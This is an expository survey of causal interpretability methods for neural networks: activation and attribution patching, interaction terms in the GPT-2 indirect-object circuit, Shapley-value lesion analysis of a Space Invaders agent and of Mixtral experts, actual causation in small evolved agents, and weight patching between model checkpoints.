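The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Giving the drug without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does not help either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the patient recovers when treated. Pearl shows that the two effects do add up to the total in linear models. In general, the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change.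 For this patient, stopping the drug while keeping the aspirin changes the outcome from 1 (recovered) to 0. The direct effect of the reverse change is therefore −1, and the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced mediation analysis for the components of language models. They studied gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-2 language models. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect here was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to its value for "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its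 value for "nurse".

Across 2,873 such prompts, the average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2, but only 0.12 in a copy with random weights. The bias therefore came from training, not the architecture. It was also concentrated in a few neurons, since patching the most influential 4% together had as much effect as patching all of them. In a related test on sentences with two occupations, 10 of the model's 144 attention heads matched the effect of all the heads.

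### Gradient estimates for large searches

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt, which is expensive in a network with millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure would change with each activation. In the formula that Cirillo and colleagues give, the estimated effect of replacing the activation f(x) with f(x̃) is

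ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂f(x)) · (f(x̃) − f(x)).

Here M is the output measure, usually the logit difference, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Each of the two inputs needs one ordinary run. A single backward pass, which training also uses to adjust weights, then gives the gradient for every component. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same reduction for connections between components, from one run per connection to a small, fixed number of runs.

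The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly, so it is wrong when the response is curved. Suppose M = f², and the patch raises f from 1 to 3. The true change in M is 8, but the gradient at f = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits such errors into a quadratic part, which usually accounts for most of the error and takes only one more calculation, and a remainder. In this example, the quadratic part is 4, which is the whole error.

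A flat region is more of a problem. If M equals f until f reaches 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, lowering f from 3 to 0 reduces M by 1, but the gradient at f = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. A variant based on integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line between the two inputs. If f is the input, that average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change in f, −3, gives the correct answer of −1.

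The accuracy of gradient estimates depends on the network. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), so measuring a few components exactly can remove much of it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a worse case in π0.5, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Gradient estimates for π0.5 had no significant correlation with the results of real patching (r = 0.089). For changes to words about direction, the gradient method predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, but real patching showed a negative effect. Gradient estimates are therefore useful for choosing candidates, but exact patching is needed to confirm them, and the estimates may miss components in flat regions.

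### Why separate effects need not add up

Exact patching of one component at a time can still mislead. Suppose an agent's output is m₁·m₂, where both mediators are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The output is then 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, so the total effect is 1. Raising either mediator alone in the corrupted run leaves the output at 0, while lowering either one alone in the clean run drops the output to 0 and removes the whole effect. The individual gains sum to 0 and the individual losses sum to 2, twice the total effect.

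| Output | Total effect | Gain from raising m₁ alone, m₂ alone | Loss from lowering m₁ alone, m₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁·m₂ | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 if either mediator is 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (m₁ + m₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The separate effects add up to the total only in the last row, where the output is a weighted sum. The other two rows are the AND and OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda use to explain why noising and denoising can disagree. In a transformer, an AND gate can arise when one attention head needs the output of an earlier one, and an OR gate when one head can stand in for another. Denoising misses both inputs of an AND gate, and noising misses both inputs of an OR gate. Researchers do not know beforehand which kind of gate is present, so it makes sense to patch in both directions. In the corrupted run, neither mediator in the product has any effect alone,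 even though the two together determine the output. A patch that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the relevant information lay elsewhere, which is how *PatchLens* interprets such a result.

Vig and colleagues found that in the small GPT-2, the indirect effects of the separate neurons summed to 4.0, whereas patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect in every version of the model.

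Part of the gap for neurons may come from measuring bias as a ratio. Suppose ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6. Each has an effect of 0.6 alone, so the separate effects sum to 6, but together they multiply the ratio by about 110, an effect of 109. On the scale of logit differences, each neuron adds 0.47 and all ten together add 4.7, so there is no interaction. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice of measure, but because two components can interact on one scale and not on another, researchers should state the scale when they claim an interaction.

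### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known test case for these problems is a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small and described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). A circuit is a set of components responsible for one behaviour. Here the behaviour is completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the missing name, "Mary". Early attention heads detect that John's name occurs twice, "S-Inhibition" heads use this to turn attention away from John (the subject, hence the S), and "Name Mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

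The model assigns a higher logit to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference is 3.56. To trace the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a component's signal only along chosen routes to later components. They used the same sentences with three unrelated names as corrupted inputs. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and it keeps 87% of the logit difference when the outputs of the other heads are replaced with their averages.

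When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that such backup, like the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues measured, is usually incomplete, so removing an important component still has a visible effect. The 5% drop shows that this effect can be small. Two "Negative Name Mover" heads work against the right answer even in the intact model. Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of circuit heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. For the worst group, the discrepancy was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so their account of the circuit was still incomplete.

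### The interaction term inside the indirect effect

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact formula for the disagreement between noising and denoising. The gain from denoising a component is Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀), and the loss from noising it is Y(x₁) − Y(x₁, M(x₀)). The two are related by

loss = gain + interaction,

interaction = Y(x₁) − Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₁)) + Y(x₀).

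The total effect is then the gain plus the direct effect plus the interaction. For m₁ in the product example, the gain and the direct effect are both 0, so the entire effect is the interaction, which is 1. For the OR gate, the interaction is −1.

Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the gain, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the loss. They argue that researchers have mistaken the loss for the effect that passes through the component alone, when it also depends on what the rest of the model is doing. This dependence is possible for every component because the residual stream always carries information around the patched component.

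The interaction is zero if the component, or everything that bypasses it, has the same activations under both inputs. It is also zero if the later layers add the two contributions, as they do when they are linear over the relevant range. Otherwise, its size is at most the product of the change in the component's output between the inputs, the change in the bypassing signals, and the greatest curvature of the later layers over that range.

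Similar inputs should therefore produce little interaction, and experiments support this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by gain and by loss. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task whose inputs differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names, and 0.15 in the medium-sized GPT-2. This also explains why the attention heads that Vig and colleagues tested seemed nearly independent, since those prompts differed only in "she" and "he".

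The interaction is also nearly absent from many artificial networks that researchers use to check their methods. These are small transformers whose weights a compiler has written to carry out a known program. In 99 of 129 such networks, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and input pair, so a method that works on these networks may still fail on a trained model.

In the indirect-object circuit, the interaction masks the measured effects of some heads and inflates those of others, depending on the direction of patching. The values below are in logits, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, and each head is identified by its layer and number.

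| Head | Role | Gain | Interaction | Loss | Rank by gain | Rank by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 | 1 | 12 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 | 4 | 20 |
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 133 | 1 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 | 144 | 144 |

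A head's gain measures what its signal can do in the corrupted run, and its loss measures what the clean run would lack without it, so neither is the head's true importance. The strongest Name Mover looks like a minor component when judged by its loss. The heads that detect the repeated name look almost irrelevant when judged by their gains, because their signal indicates which of two names to avoid, which doesn't help in a corrupted prompt that contains neither name. Swapping the names instead makes the two inputs more alike, and the rankings by gain and loss then nearly agree, but four heads that detect the repetition drop out of the top 26.

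Groups of heads interact as well. Patching all 144 heads with corrupted activations lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 drop from patching only the circuit's 26 heads. The other 118 heads favour the correct name when the circuit is intact (patching them lowers the difference by 1.44) but favour the wrong name when the circuit is disabled.

A negative interaction does not show which other components are responsible for it. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers have negative interactions, but three of them had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were working. Head 10.2 did substitute for the Name Movers, although its interaction with the rest of the model is close to zero. Its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once they were disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had to patch heads in combination to find such relationships, though averaging over a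 sample of combinations is one way to avoid testing them all. They recommend reporting the interaction as a warning sign instead of trying to eliminate it.

### What patching one site at a time can miss

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines which explanations single-site patching could rule out even in principle. Suppose head A feeds head B, their outputs are the numbers a and b, and the connection between them is b = a. Both outputs are 0 in the clean run. Patching A to 1 makes B recompute, so the state (a, b) becomes (1, 1). Patching B to 1 leaves A unchanged and gives (0, 1). Whatever values the researcher tries, patching one head at a time only produces states where b = a or a = 0.

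Two explanations of the model's output, y = b and y = b + a(b − a), both fit every single-site measurement perfectly, because the extra term is zero whenever b = a or a = 0. If the researcher sets both heads, for example to a = 1 and b = 2, the first explanation gives y = 2 and the second gives y = 3.

Single-site patching leaves more undetermined as the number of heads grows. For two sites with linear connections, a cubic polynomial that predicts the output has 10 coefficients, and single-site patching can determine only 7 combinations of them. For five sites, it can determine only 16 combinations of 56 coefficients. Kadu and colleagues prove that the gap depends on how one site feeds the next. If the connection involves normalisation (rescaling a signal to a standard size), only terms of degree 5 or higher can go undetected. With the softmax function that attention uses, no polynomial term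 can go entirely undetected.

These proofs concern idealised connections, so Kadu and colleagues also analysed 185 runs, each of which patched a pair of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B. In every run, single-site patching constrained every cubic term at least slightly. For each run, they used the measured connection to predict the term that single-site patching would constrain least, like a(b − a) above. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of this term was more than ten times larger under joint patching, which sets both sites at once, than under single-site patching. This comparison shows how visible such an interaction would be if it existed, but it does not show that the model's output contains one.

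To test for an actual interaction, they propose a four-point contrast. Let Y(u, v) be the output when the researcher sets A to u and B to v, with 0 meaning that a head keeps its clean output. The contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0).

T is the amount by which B's effect changes when A moves from its clean output to u. It has the same form as the interaction in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, but here only one upstream head changes, not the entire input. Single-site patching supplies Y(0, v) and Y(0, 0). Y(u, v) and Y(u, 0) need extra runs that set both heads, because B recomputes when only A is patched. Setting both heads may produce combinations of activations that no real input would.

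Kadu and colleagues applied the test to pairs of S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads in the indirect-object circuit. In the median run, altering the S-Inhibition head changed the Name Mover head's effect by a root mean square of 2.62% of its typical size across 256 combinations of settings. The largest change for a single combination within a run had a median of 17.4% across runs.

This small number is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the same Name Movers. Their method changes everything around the head at once, while this test changes one S-Inhibition head and fixes the Name Mover's output by hand. Fixing the output blocks the S-Inhibition head's normal effect, which is to change what the Name Movers attend to and therefore what they copy. The test therefore shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively, but not that the heads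 work independently.

This would have been hard to predict from single-site data. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic polynomial to those data and used it to predict T, with a typical error of 7.45 logits. Guessing that T was zero gave a typical error of 0.010 logits.

Kadu and colleagues label the comparison of the 185 runs post hoc because they had inspected the data before choosing the analysis, and they call the four-point result exploratory. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates. But the plan also required a comparison with heads that have no known role in the circuit, and most of the contrasts for those heads were too close to numerical noise to measure reliably. Because the plan required every criterion to pass, they still treat the whole four-point result as exploratory.

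## Removing every unit and connection of a small game-playing agent

A language model has too many components for researchers to test every combination, but they can experiment more thoroughly on a much smaller agent. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) took a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders and removed its 19 neurons and 51 connections, first one at a time and then in about 70,000 combinations. They call a removal a lesion, by analogy with brain damage. A lesioned connection passes on no signal, as if its weight were zero. Lesioning a neuron does this to all of its connections. The remaining weights stay fixed, so the network cannot relearn what it has lost.

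### The agent and its single lesions

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compresses each frame of the game into six numbers. The agent receives the numbers for two frames, because a single frame does not show which way a shot is travelling, and chooses one of six actions. It has 12 input neurons, six output neurons and only one neuron in between.

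An evolutionary algorithm produced the network by adding and deleting neurons and connections and adjusting weights. Fakhar and Hilgetag ran the algorithm 32 times and kept the network with the highest score. This network averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. It scores 129 when its weights are shuffled and 175 when noise replaces the game's features, so it has learned something about the game. It is still weak compared with people, who average 1,652 points.

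Each network with a single lesion played 8,192 games. Removing input neuron −1 or −9 (the inputs have negative numbers) did the most harm of any neuron. Removing neuron 4 or −5 raised the score, and removing most of the others, including neuron 0, made little difference. Lesions of single connections partly matched these results, since cutting one connection from neuron −1 or one from neuron −9 was also harmful. But the most damaging lesion of all was to neuron 0's connection to itself, which feeds the neuron's output back as an input. Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections, including this one, did little harm.

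### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

Fakhar and Hilgetag scored the combined lesions with multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which Alon Keinan and colleagues introduced in 2004. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied the method to yeast genes and to the neurons of a worm. The method treats the parts of a system as players in a cooperative game. The worth of a group S, written v(S), is the system's score when the parts in S are intact and the rest are missing.

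Imagine restoring the parts one by one to a network that has lost them all. Each part receives credit for the change in score when it returns. That credit depends on which parts came back earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over all n! possible orders of n parts:

γ_i = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_i(R) ∪ {i}) − v(S_i(R))].

Here R is an order of the parts, and S_i(R) is the set of parts that come before part i. Nineteen neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁷ ways, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and another 1,000 of the connections. Each lesioned network played 16 games.

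Suppose an agent scores 10 when units A and B are both intact, and 0 otherwise. Removing either unit lowers the score by 10. Scoring units by single lesions therefore assigns 10 points to each, for a total of 20, twice the agent's actual score. If both units are removed and A is restored first, A adds 0 and B adds 10, and restoring B first reverses these contributions. Each unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, (0 + 10)/2 = 5.

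If either unit alone is enough for the full 10 points, removing one doesn't lower the score, so each unit's single-lesion effect is 0. The first unit restored adds 10 points and the second adds none, so averaged over both orders, each Shapley value is again 5.

### Two lesions that cancel out

Neuron 0 is the most important neuron in the Space Invaders agent by Shapley value, and its connection to itself is the most important connection. Input neuron −4 has a large negative Shapley value, so its presence lowers the score on average. The analysis traced this effect to the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0. Single lesions did not reveal it because cutting that connection alone changes little.

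Fakhar and Hilgetag then recorded the neurons' activity to find out why. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Neuron −4 excites it, and the loop inhibits it. In the intact agent, the inhibition is strong enough for the agent to choose other actions, often that of neuron 4, which depends on input from neuron −1. Without the loop, nothing counteracts the excitation. The activity of neurons −1 and −4 also tends to move in opposite directions, so neuron 4 weakens just as neuron 0 grows stronger, and the agent stands still under fire. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well removes the excitation and restores the score. Removing neuron 0 entirely does so little harm because it cuts both connections.

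Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, and they first described it in cats. In people, as *Improved Network Performance via Antagonism* (2010) recounts, damage to one side of the brain can reduce spatial attention, and a second lesion on the other side often restores part of it. One theory is that the first lesion frees a competing region from inhibition. The Space Invaders agent shows that this kind of competition is sufficient to produce the effect without relearning. The agent's design is also clumsy, because evolution added a loop to cancel the harmful connection when it could have deleted the connection.

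In a simplified version, A is the loop and B is the harmful connection. The agent scores 0 if A is missing and B is intact, and 10 otherwise.

| Case | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Shapley values of A and B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score needs both units | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5, 5 | −10 |
| A cancels the harm from B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5, −5 | 10 |

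The last column uses a measure from Kaufman and colleagues, which is the Shapley value of the pair treated as a single unit, minus the value of each unit when the other is missing. A positive result indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy, so the measure separates the first two rows, which the Shapley values alone do not. Like the interaction term in activation patching, it shows how much one part's effect depends on another.

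Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the loop and the connection from neuron −4 had the strongest synergy of any pair. "Synergy" is misleading here, because the agent plays just as well without either of them. A positive interaction means only that each connection contributes more, or does less harm, when the other is present.

The mechanism explains the ranking of the connections better than that of the neurons. When the experimenters remove whole neurons, they can remove the loop only by removing neuron 0, which also removes the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0. The harmful input therefore never acts without the loop. Removing neuron 0 from the intact agent has little effect, so it must rank first because of its effect in networks that have also lost other neurons. One possible explanation is that neuron 0, as an output neuron, keeps a constant output after losing its connections, and that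 this output can determine the agent's action once other lesions have weakened the competing actions.

### What the average leaves out

If parts are restored in random order, on average half of the others are still missing when a given part returns. The Shapley value of a connection in this agent therefore mostly describes networks that have lost many of their other 50 connections. The connection from neuron −4 has a large negative value, yet removing it from the intact agent does not improve performance. A single lesion is the right experiment for predicting the effect of changing one weight. The Shapley value is more useful as a warning that the effect may differ after other changes.

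Fakhar and Hilgetag interpret a value of 80 as 23% of the agent's score of 337. This assumes that a fully lesioned agent would score zero, because the values add up to the intact agent's score minus its score with every part removed.

An ordinary Shapley value is a single number for the whole game, so it does not show when a part matters. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compare this to an orchestra in which a cellist plays one brilliant short solo but may still get a mediocre value, because other cellists play the same notes as her for the rest of the piece. They calculated a separate value for each moment instead. They tested this on a network with 36 internal neurons that generates a chaotic sequence of numbers. At each step, the neurons' contributions add up to the network's output.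 One neuron's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution to the output was large. Neurons with very similar activity also made quite different contributions, so recordings of activity are a poor guide to a neuron's contribution to the output.

A Shapley value also doesn't explain how a part produces its effect. In the Space Invaders study, the experimenters used Shapley values to identify two important connections, but needed the recordings to work out what those connections did. They also looked for other cancelling pairs, but sampled only 100 orders instead of 1,000 and kept only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary and affects how many pairs they found. They studied only one network, one game and one measure of success. It remains unknown how common such pairs are in larger networks.

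Even so, the study is good evidence against relying on single lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that disturbed them more tended to lower the score more, which would have seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking. The Shapley values showed no such relationship. The two measures that agreed both came from removing one part at a time, so neither could reveal two parts whose effects cancel out.

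### Larger networks

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same method to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each layer of this model contains eight alternative subnetworks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. Sampling 1,000 orders of its 256 experts took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer had little effect. The model normally solved about 65% of a separate set of school mathematics problems. Removing the expert that contributed least to arithmetic raised this slightly, and removing the 70 that contributed least lowered it by only 14%. Removing the 40 that contributed most reduced it to zero. These tests support the ranking, but they do not show which experts can substitute for one another.

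Dixit and colleagues also found that large weights do not reliably indicate importance. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. When a network had only about as many neurons as the task required, and training did not penalise large weights, the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. The correlation was high when training did penalise large weights, especially with the penalty that pushes many weights to nearly zero.

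Two papers from 2026 use similar methods for practical purposes. *SHAPE* (2026) approximates Shapley values for groups of experts to decide which ones to delete from a language model. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among language-model agents that work as a team. In one of its cases, removing one agent at a time gave three roles 0, 8 and 0 points of credit, while a method that samples combinations gave them 3, 11 and 0.

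Researchers can test every combination if they first narrow down the candidates. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the indirect object. They were looking for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, not dividing credit among them. They also compared ten training runs of another language model that differed only in their random seed. Among runs with comparable accuracy, some used one head for the task, some two and some at least three. A ranking of parts may therefore hold only for the network that produced it. The same caution applies to the Space Invaders agent, which was the best of 32.

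### The causes of one particular action

A Shapley value based on average scores cannot explain why an agent made a certain move at a certain moment. For example, the loop in the Space Invaders agent has a high average value, but whenever neuron −4 is inactive, the loop has nothing to cancel and so is not a cause of what the agent does then. The study of actual causation deals with the causes of single events. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) applies it to small evolved agents that move left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others.

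Their agents have up to eight units, each either on or off: two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. The method starts with an event y, such as a motor being on, and considers every set of units one step earlier, in the states x that they actually had. It treats all earlier states of the network as equally likely and asks how much y raises the probability of x. For an event that involves one unit, the strength of the link is

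α = log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)].

The actual cause is the smallest set of units with the largest α. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with AND gates, which turn on only when both inputs are on. If a gate is on, both inputs must have been on, so the probability of that input state rises from 1/4 to 1. The two inputs together are the cause, with a strength of 2 bits. If the gate is off because its first input was off and its second on, the first input alone is the cause. The first input is off in two of the three input states that turn the gate off, so the probability that it was off rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the strength is log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

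An action may involve several units, and the method also checks whether their joint state has a cause beyond the causes of the individual units' states. In one step that Juel and colleagues describe, an agent moved right because its first motor was off and its second was on. The first motor was off because sensor S2 and hidden unit D were on. The second was on because S2 was on and hidden units B and C were off. Sensor S1 is connected to both motors but was not part of any cause in this step. It did contribute when the agent made the same move 17 steps later.

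To trace an action further back, Juel and colleagues take all the units in its direct causes, find the causes of their states, and repeat this for up to 15 steps or until only sensors remain. They compared agents from three versions of the task: a baseline, one with a single sensor, and one with more block sizes to tell apart. In both harder versions, the chains of causes lasted longer, were more varied and had greater total strength. Only the single-sensor agents, which have to rely more on memory, had chains with a larger share of hidden units than in the baseline. That comparison uses the 11 of 50 single-sensor agents that succeeded in more than 80% of trials. Juel and colleagues leave open whether a cause of a cause is always a cause of the action itself, so some parts of a chain may not explain the action.

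Agents that perform equally well can also differ in what causes their actions. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, examined 97 evolved agents that had all learned to follow a set of paths to the end. The hidden units' share in causing actions varied widely between agents. Albantakis calculated this share with a Shapley value, which here divides the strength of one cause among its units instead of dividing an average score.

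There are other definitions of an actual cause. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Caus­al Inputs*, use one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of variables is a cause of an outcome if:

- the variables had the stated values and the outcome occurred;
- changing those values would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had;
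- no smaller part of the set meets these conditions.

Suppose units A and B are both on. If the outcome needs both, each is a cause by itself. If either is enough, only the pair is a cause, because the outcome still occurs when just one is changed. This definition distinguishes the two cases, while the Shapley value gives the same answer for both. Holding other variables fixed also helps with self-repair in language models, where McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the original layer or the circuits that compensate for its loss. If the compensating circuits are held at their normal, inactive value, removing the original layer's output changes the result, so that layer counts as a cause.

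These methods are limited to small systems because they must search so many combinations. Eight binary units have 256 possible states, but 43 have almost nine trillion. Albantakis and colleagues managed to trace one "move left" back through an agent built from 72 sparsely connected logic gates. At the level of gates, they found separate causes for the two motor states but none for their combination. When they grouped the gates into seven larger units, the combination did have a cause, with a strength of 0.35 bits. Their software could not exhaustively calculate a related quantity, integrated information, for the 43 gates in the agent's hidden units. In 2026, He and colleagues were still using networks of four and five units to calculate integrated information exactly.

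Strobel and colleagues have gone further with the Halpern–Pearl definition. In their search, each variable can be changed, held fixed or left to follow its usual equation, which gives about 23 trillion possibilities for 28 variables. Their algorithm calculates bounds on the network's output for whole groups of possibilities, so it doesn't have to check each one. It found every minimal cause in models of up to 28 variables within three minutes per case. More than two thirds of the cases had several such causes, so a method that reports only one would often give an incomplete explanation. The variables are features of the network's input, such as a loan applicant's income and expenses, and the algorithm does not trace a decision through the network's internal units.

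## Comparing a model before and after training

Training can change all of a model's weights at once, and many of its decisions with them. If the original and trained versions receive the same input and draw no random numbers, any difference between their outputs must come from the weights. Finding out which weight changes cause which changes in the decisions is much harder. Measuring both checkpoints can't separate the effects of changes that happened together. To separate them, researchers intervene by building hybrids that take some activations or weights from one checkpoint and the rest from the other.

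Comparing activations can lead to a different conclusion than comparing weights. Suppose the smell agent has two neurons in a row. The first computes h = w·s, the second computes g = v·h, and the agent moves right when g exceeds 1.5. Both weights start at 1, and training raises w to 2 but leaves v unchanged. When the smell s is 1, both h and g rise from 1 to 2 after training, so the agent moves right instead of left.

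| Copied from the trained agent into the original (s = 1) | h | g | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | left |
| Activation h | 2 | 2 | right |
| Activation g | 1 | 2 | right |
| Weight w | 2 | 2 | right |
| Weight v | 1 | 1 | left |

Copying either neuron's activation transfers the new decision, although only the first neuron's weight changed. The second neuron's activation differs between the two agents because it depends on the first neuron's activation.

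### An existing circuit, strengthened and enlarged

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced activation patching between checkpoints. In its task, a language model is given a list of what seven boxes contain ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q") and has to name the object in one of them. Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time. Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on conversations, scored 67%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes.

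In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads that performs the task. Some heads detect the position of the right object in the list, others pass this position on, and the rest use it to retrieve the object. When the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average, the 72 heads alone matched the full model's score of 66%. The same heads scored 65% in Vicuna and 73% and 72% in the two arithmetic models. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero.

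The researchers then gave Llama-7B and an arithmetic model the same prompt and copied the outputs of one group of heads at a time from the arithmetic model into Llama-7B. This intervention showed where the improvement takes effect. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the arithmetic model's accuracy, while copying those of the heads that pass on the position helped substantially, but less. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had enhanced an existing mechanism rather than replaced it.

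The paper's figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. The original 72 heads account for at most 7 of the 16 percentage points that arithmetic training added, and the rest requires other heads. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one, so training enlarged the circuit as well as strengthening it. The patching experiment also doesn't show that the fetching heads' own weights improved. Like the second neuron in the example, those heads may have produced better outputs because they received better inputs.

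### Weight patching

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed that ambiguity by copying the weights of a single head or neuron from a version of the model trained to follow instructions into the base model, then running the hybrid on an unchanged prompt. For a neuron, they copied all the weights that determine its activation and those through which it adds to the residual stream. For an attention head, they copied only the query weights, which affect which tokens the head attends to, and the output weights. They left out the key and value weights because several heads may share them.

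The method also needs a measure of success. The score of a single next word is a poor one, because an instruction such as "use no commas" applies to a whole answer. Sun and colleagues instead used a direction inside the network, which they found in two steps.

1. They ran the trained model on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it. At each layer, the average difference between the activations gives a direction.
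2. They added each layer's direction to the base model's activations and kept the one that best restored the instructed behaviour. Call this direction v.

For a model M and a prompt x, let F(M, x) be the similarity between v and the model's activation at the chosen layer. The score of a component c is

E(c) = average over prompts of [F(base with c's trained weights, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(trained, x) − F(base, x)].

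If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the trained model and 0.3 in the hybrid, then E = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so this one component recovers a quarter of the difference. The score measures only the recovery of an internal state, so the model's answers must be tested separately.

Sun and colleagues applied the method to three pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. From a standard test of instruction following, they used six tasks, such as answering in capital letters, adding a title and avoiding commas. They left out the test's other tasks because the directions for those were too weak, so the results may not hold for instructions without a clear internal direction.

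On the capital-letters task, weight patching pointed mainly to neurons in early layers. Patching activations from the trained model into the base model, scored with the same measure, pointed mainly to heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons. The two lists overlapped little. Sun and colleagues suggest that training writes the instruction-following signal into early neurons, and that the middle-layer heads collect it and pass it on.

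If so, tracing back from the heads should lead to the same neurons. For each of the 20 heads that ranked highest under activation patching, the researchers estimated which earlier neurons' weight changes contributed most to the input that the head depends on. They compared these neurons with the ones that weight patching had found directly. The overlap, averaged over the six tasks and all 20 heads, was 35% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 34% in the 8-billion and 37% in the 13-billion. For the best-matching head, it was between 54% and 57%. This is reasonable support for the idea, although some overlap would occur anyway because both lists depend on the same weight changes.

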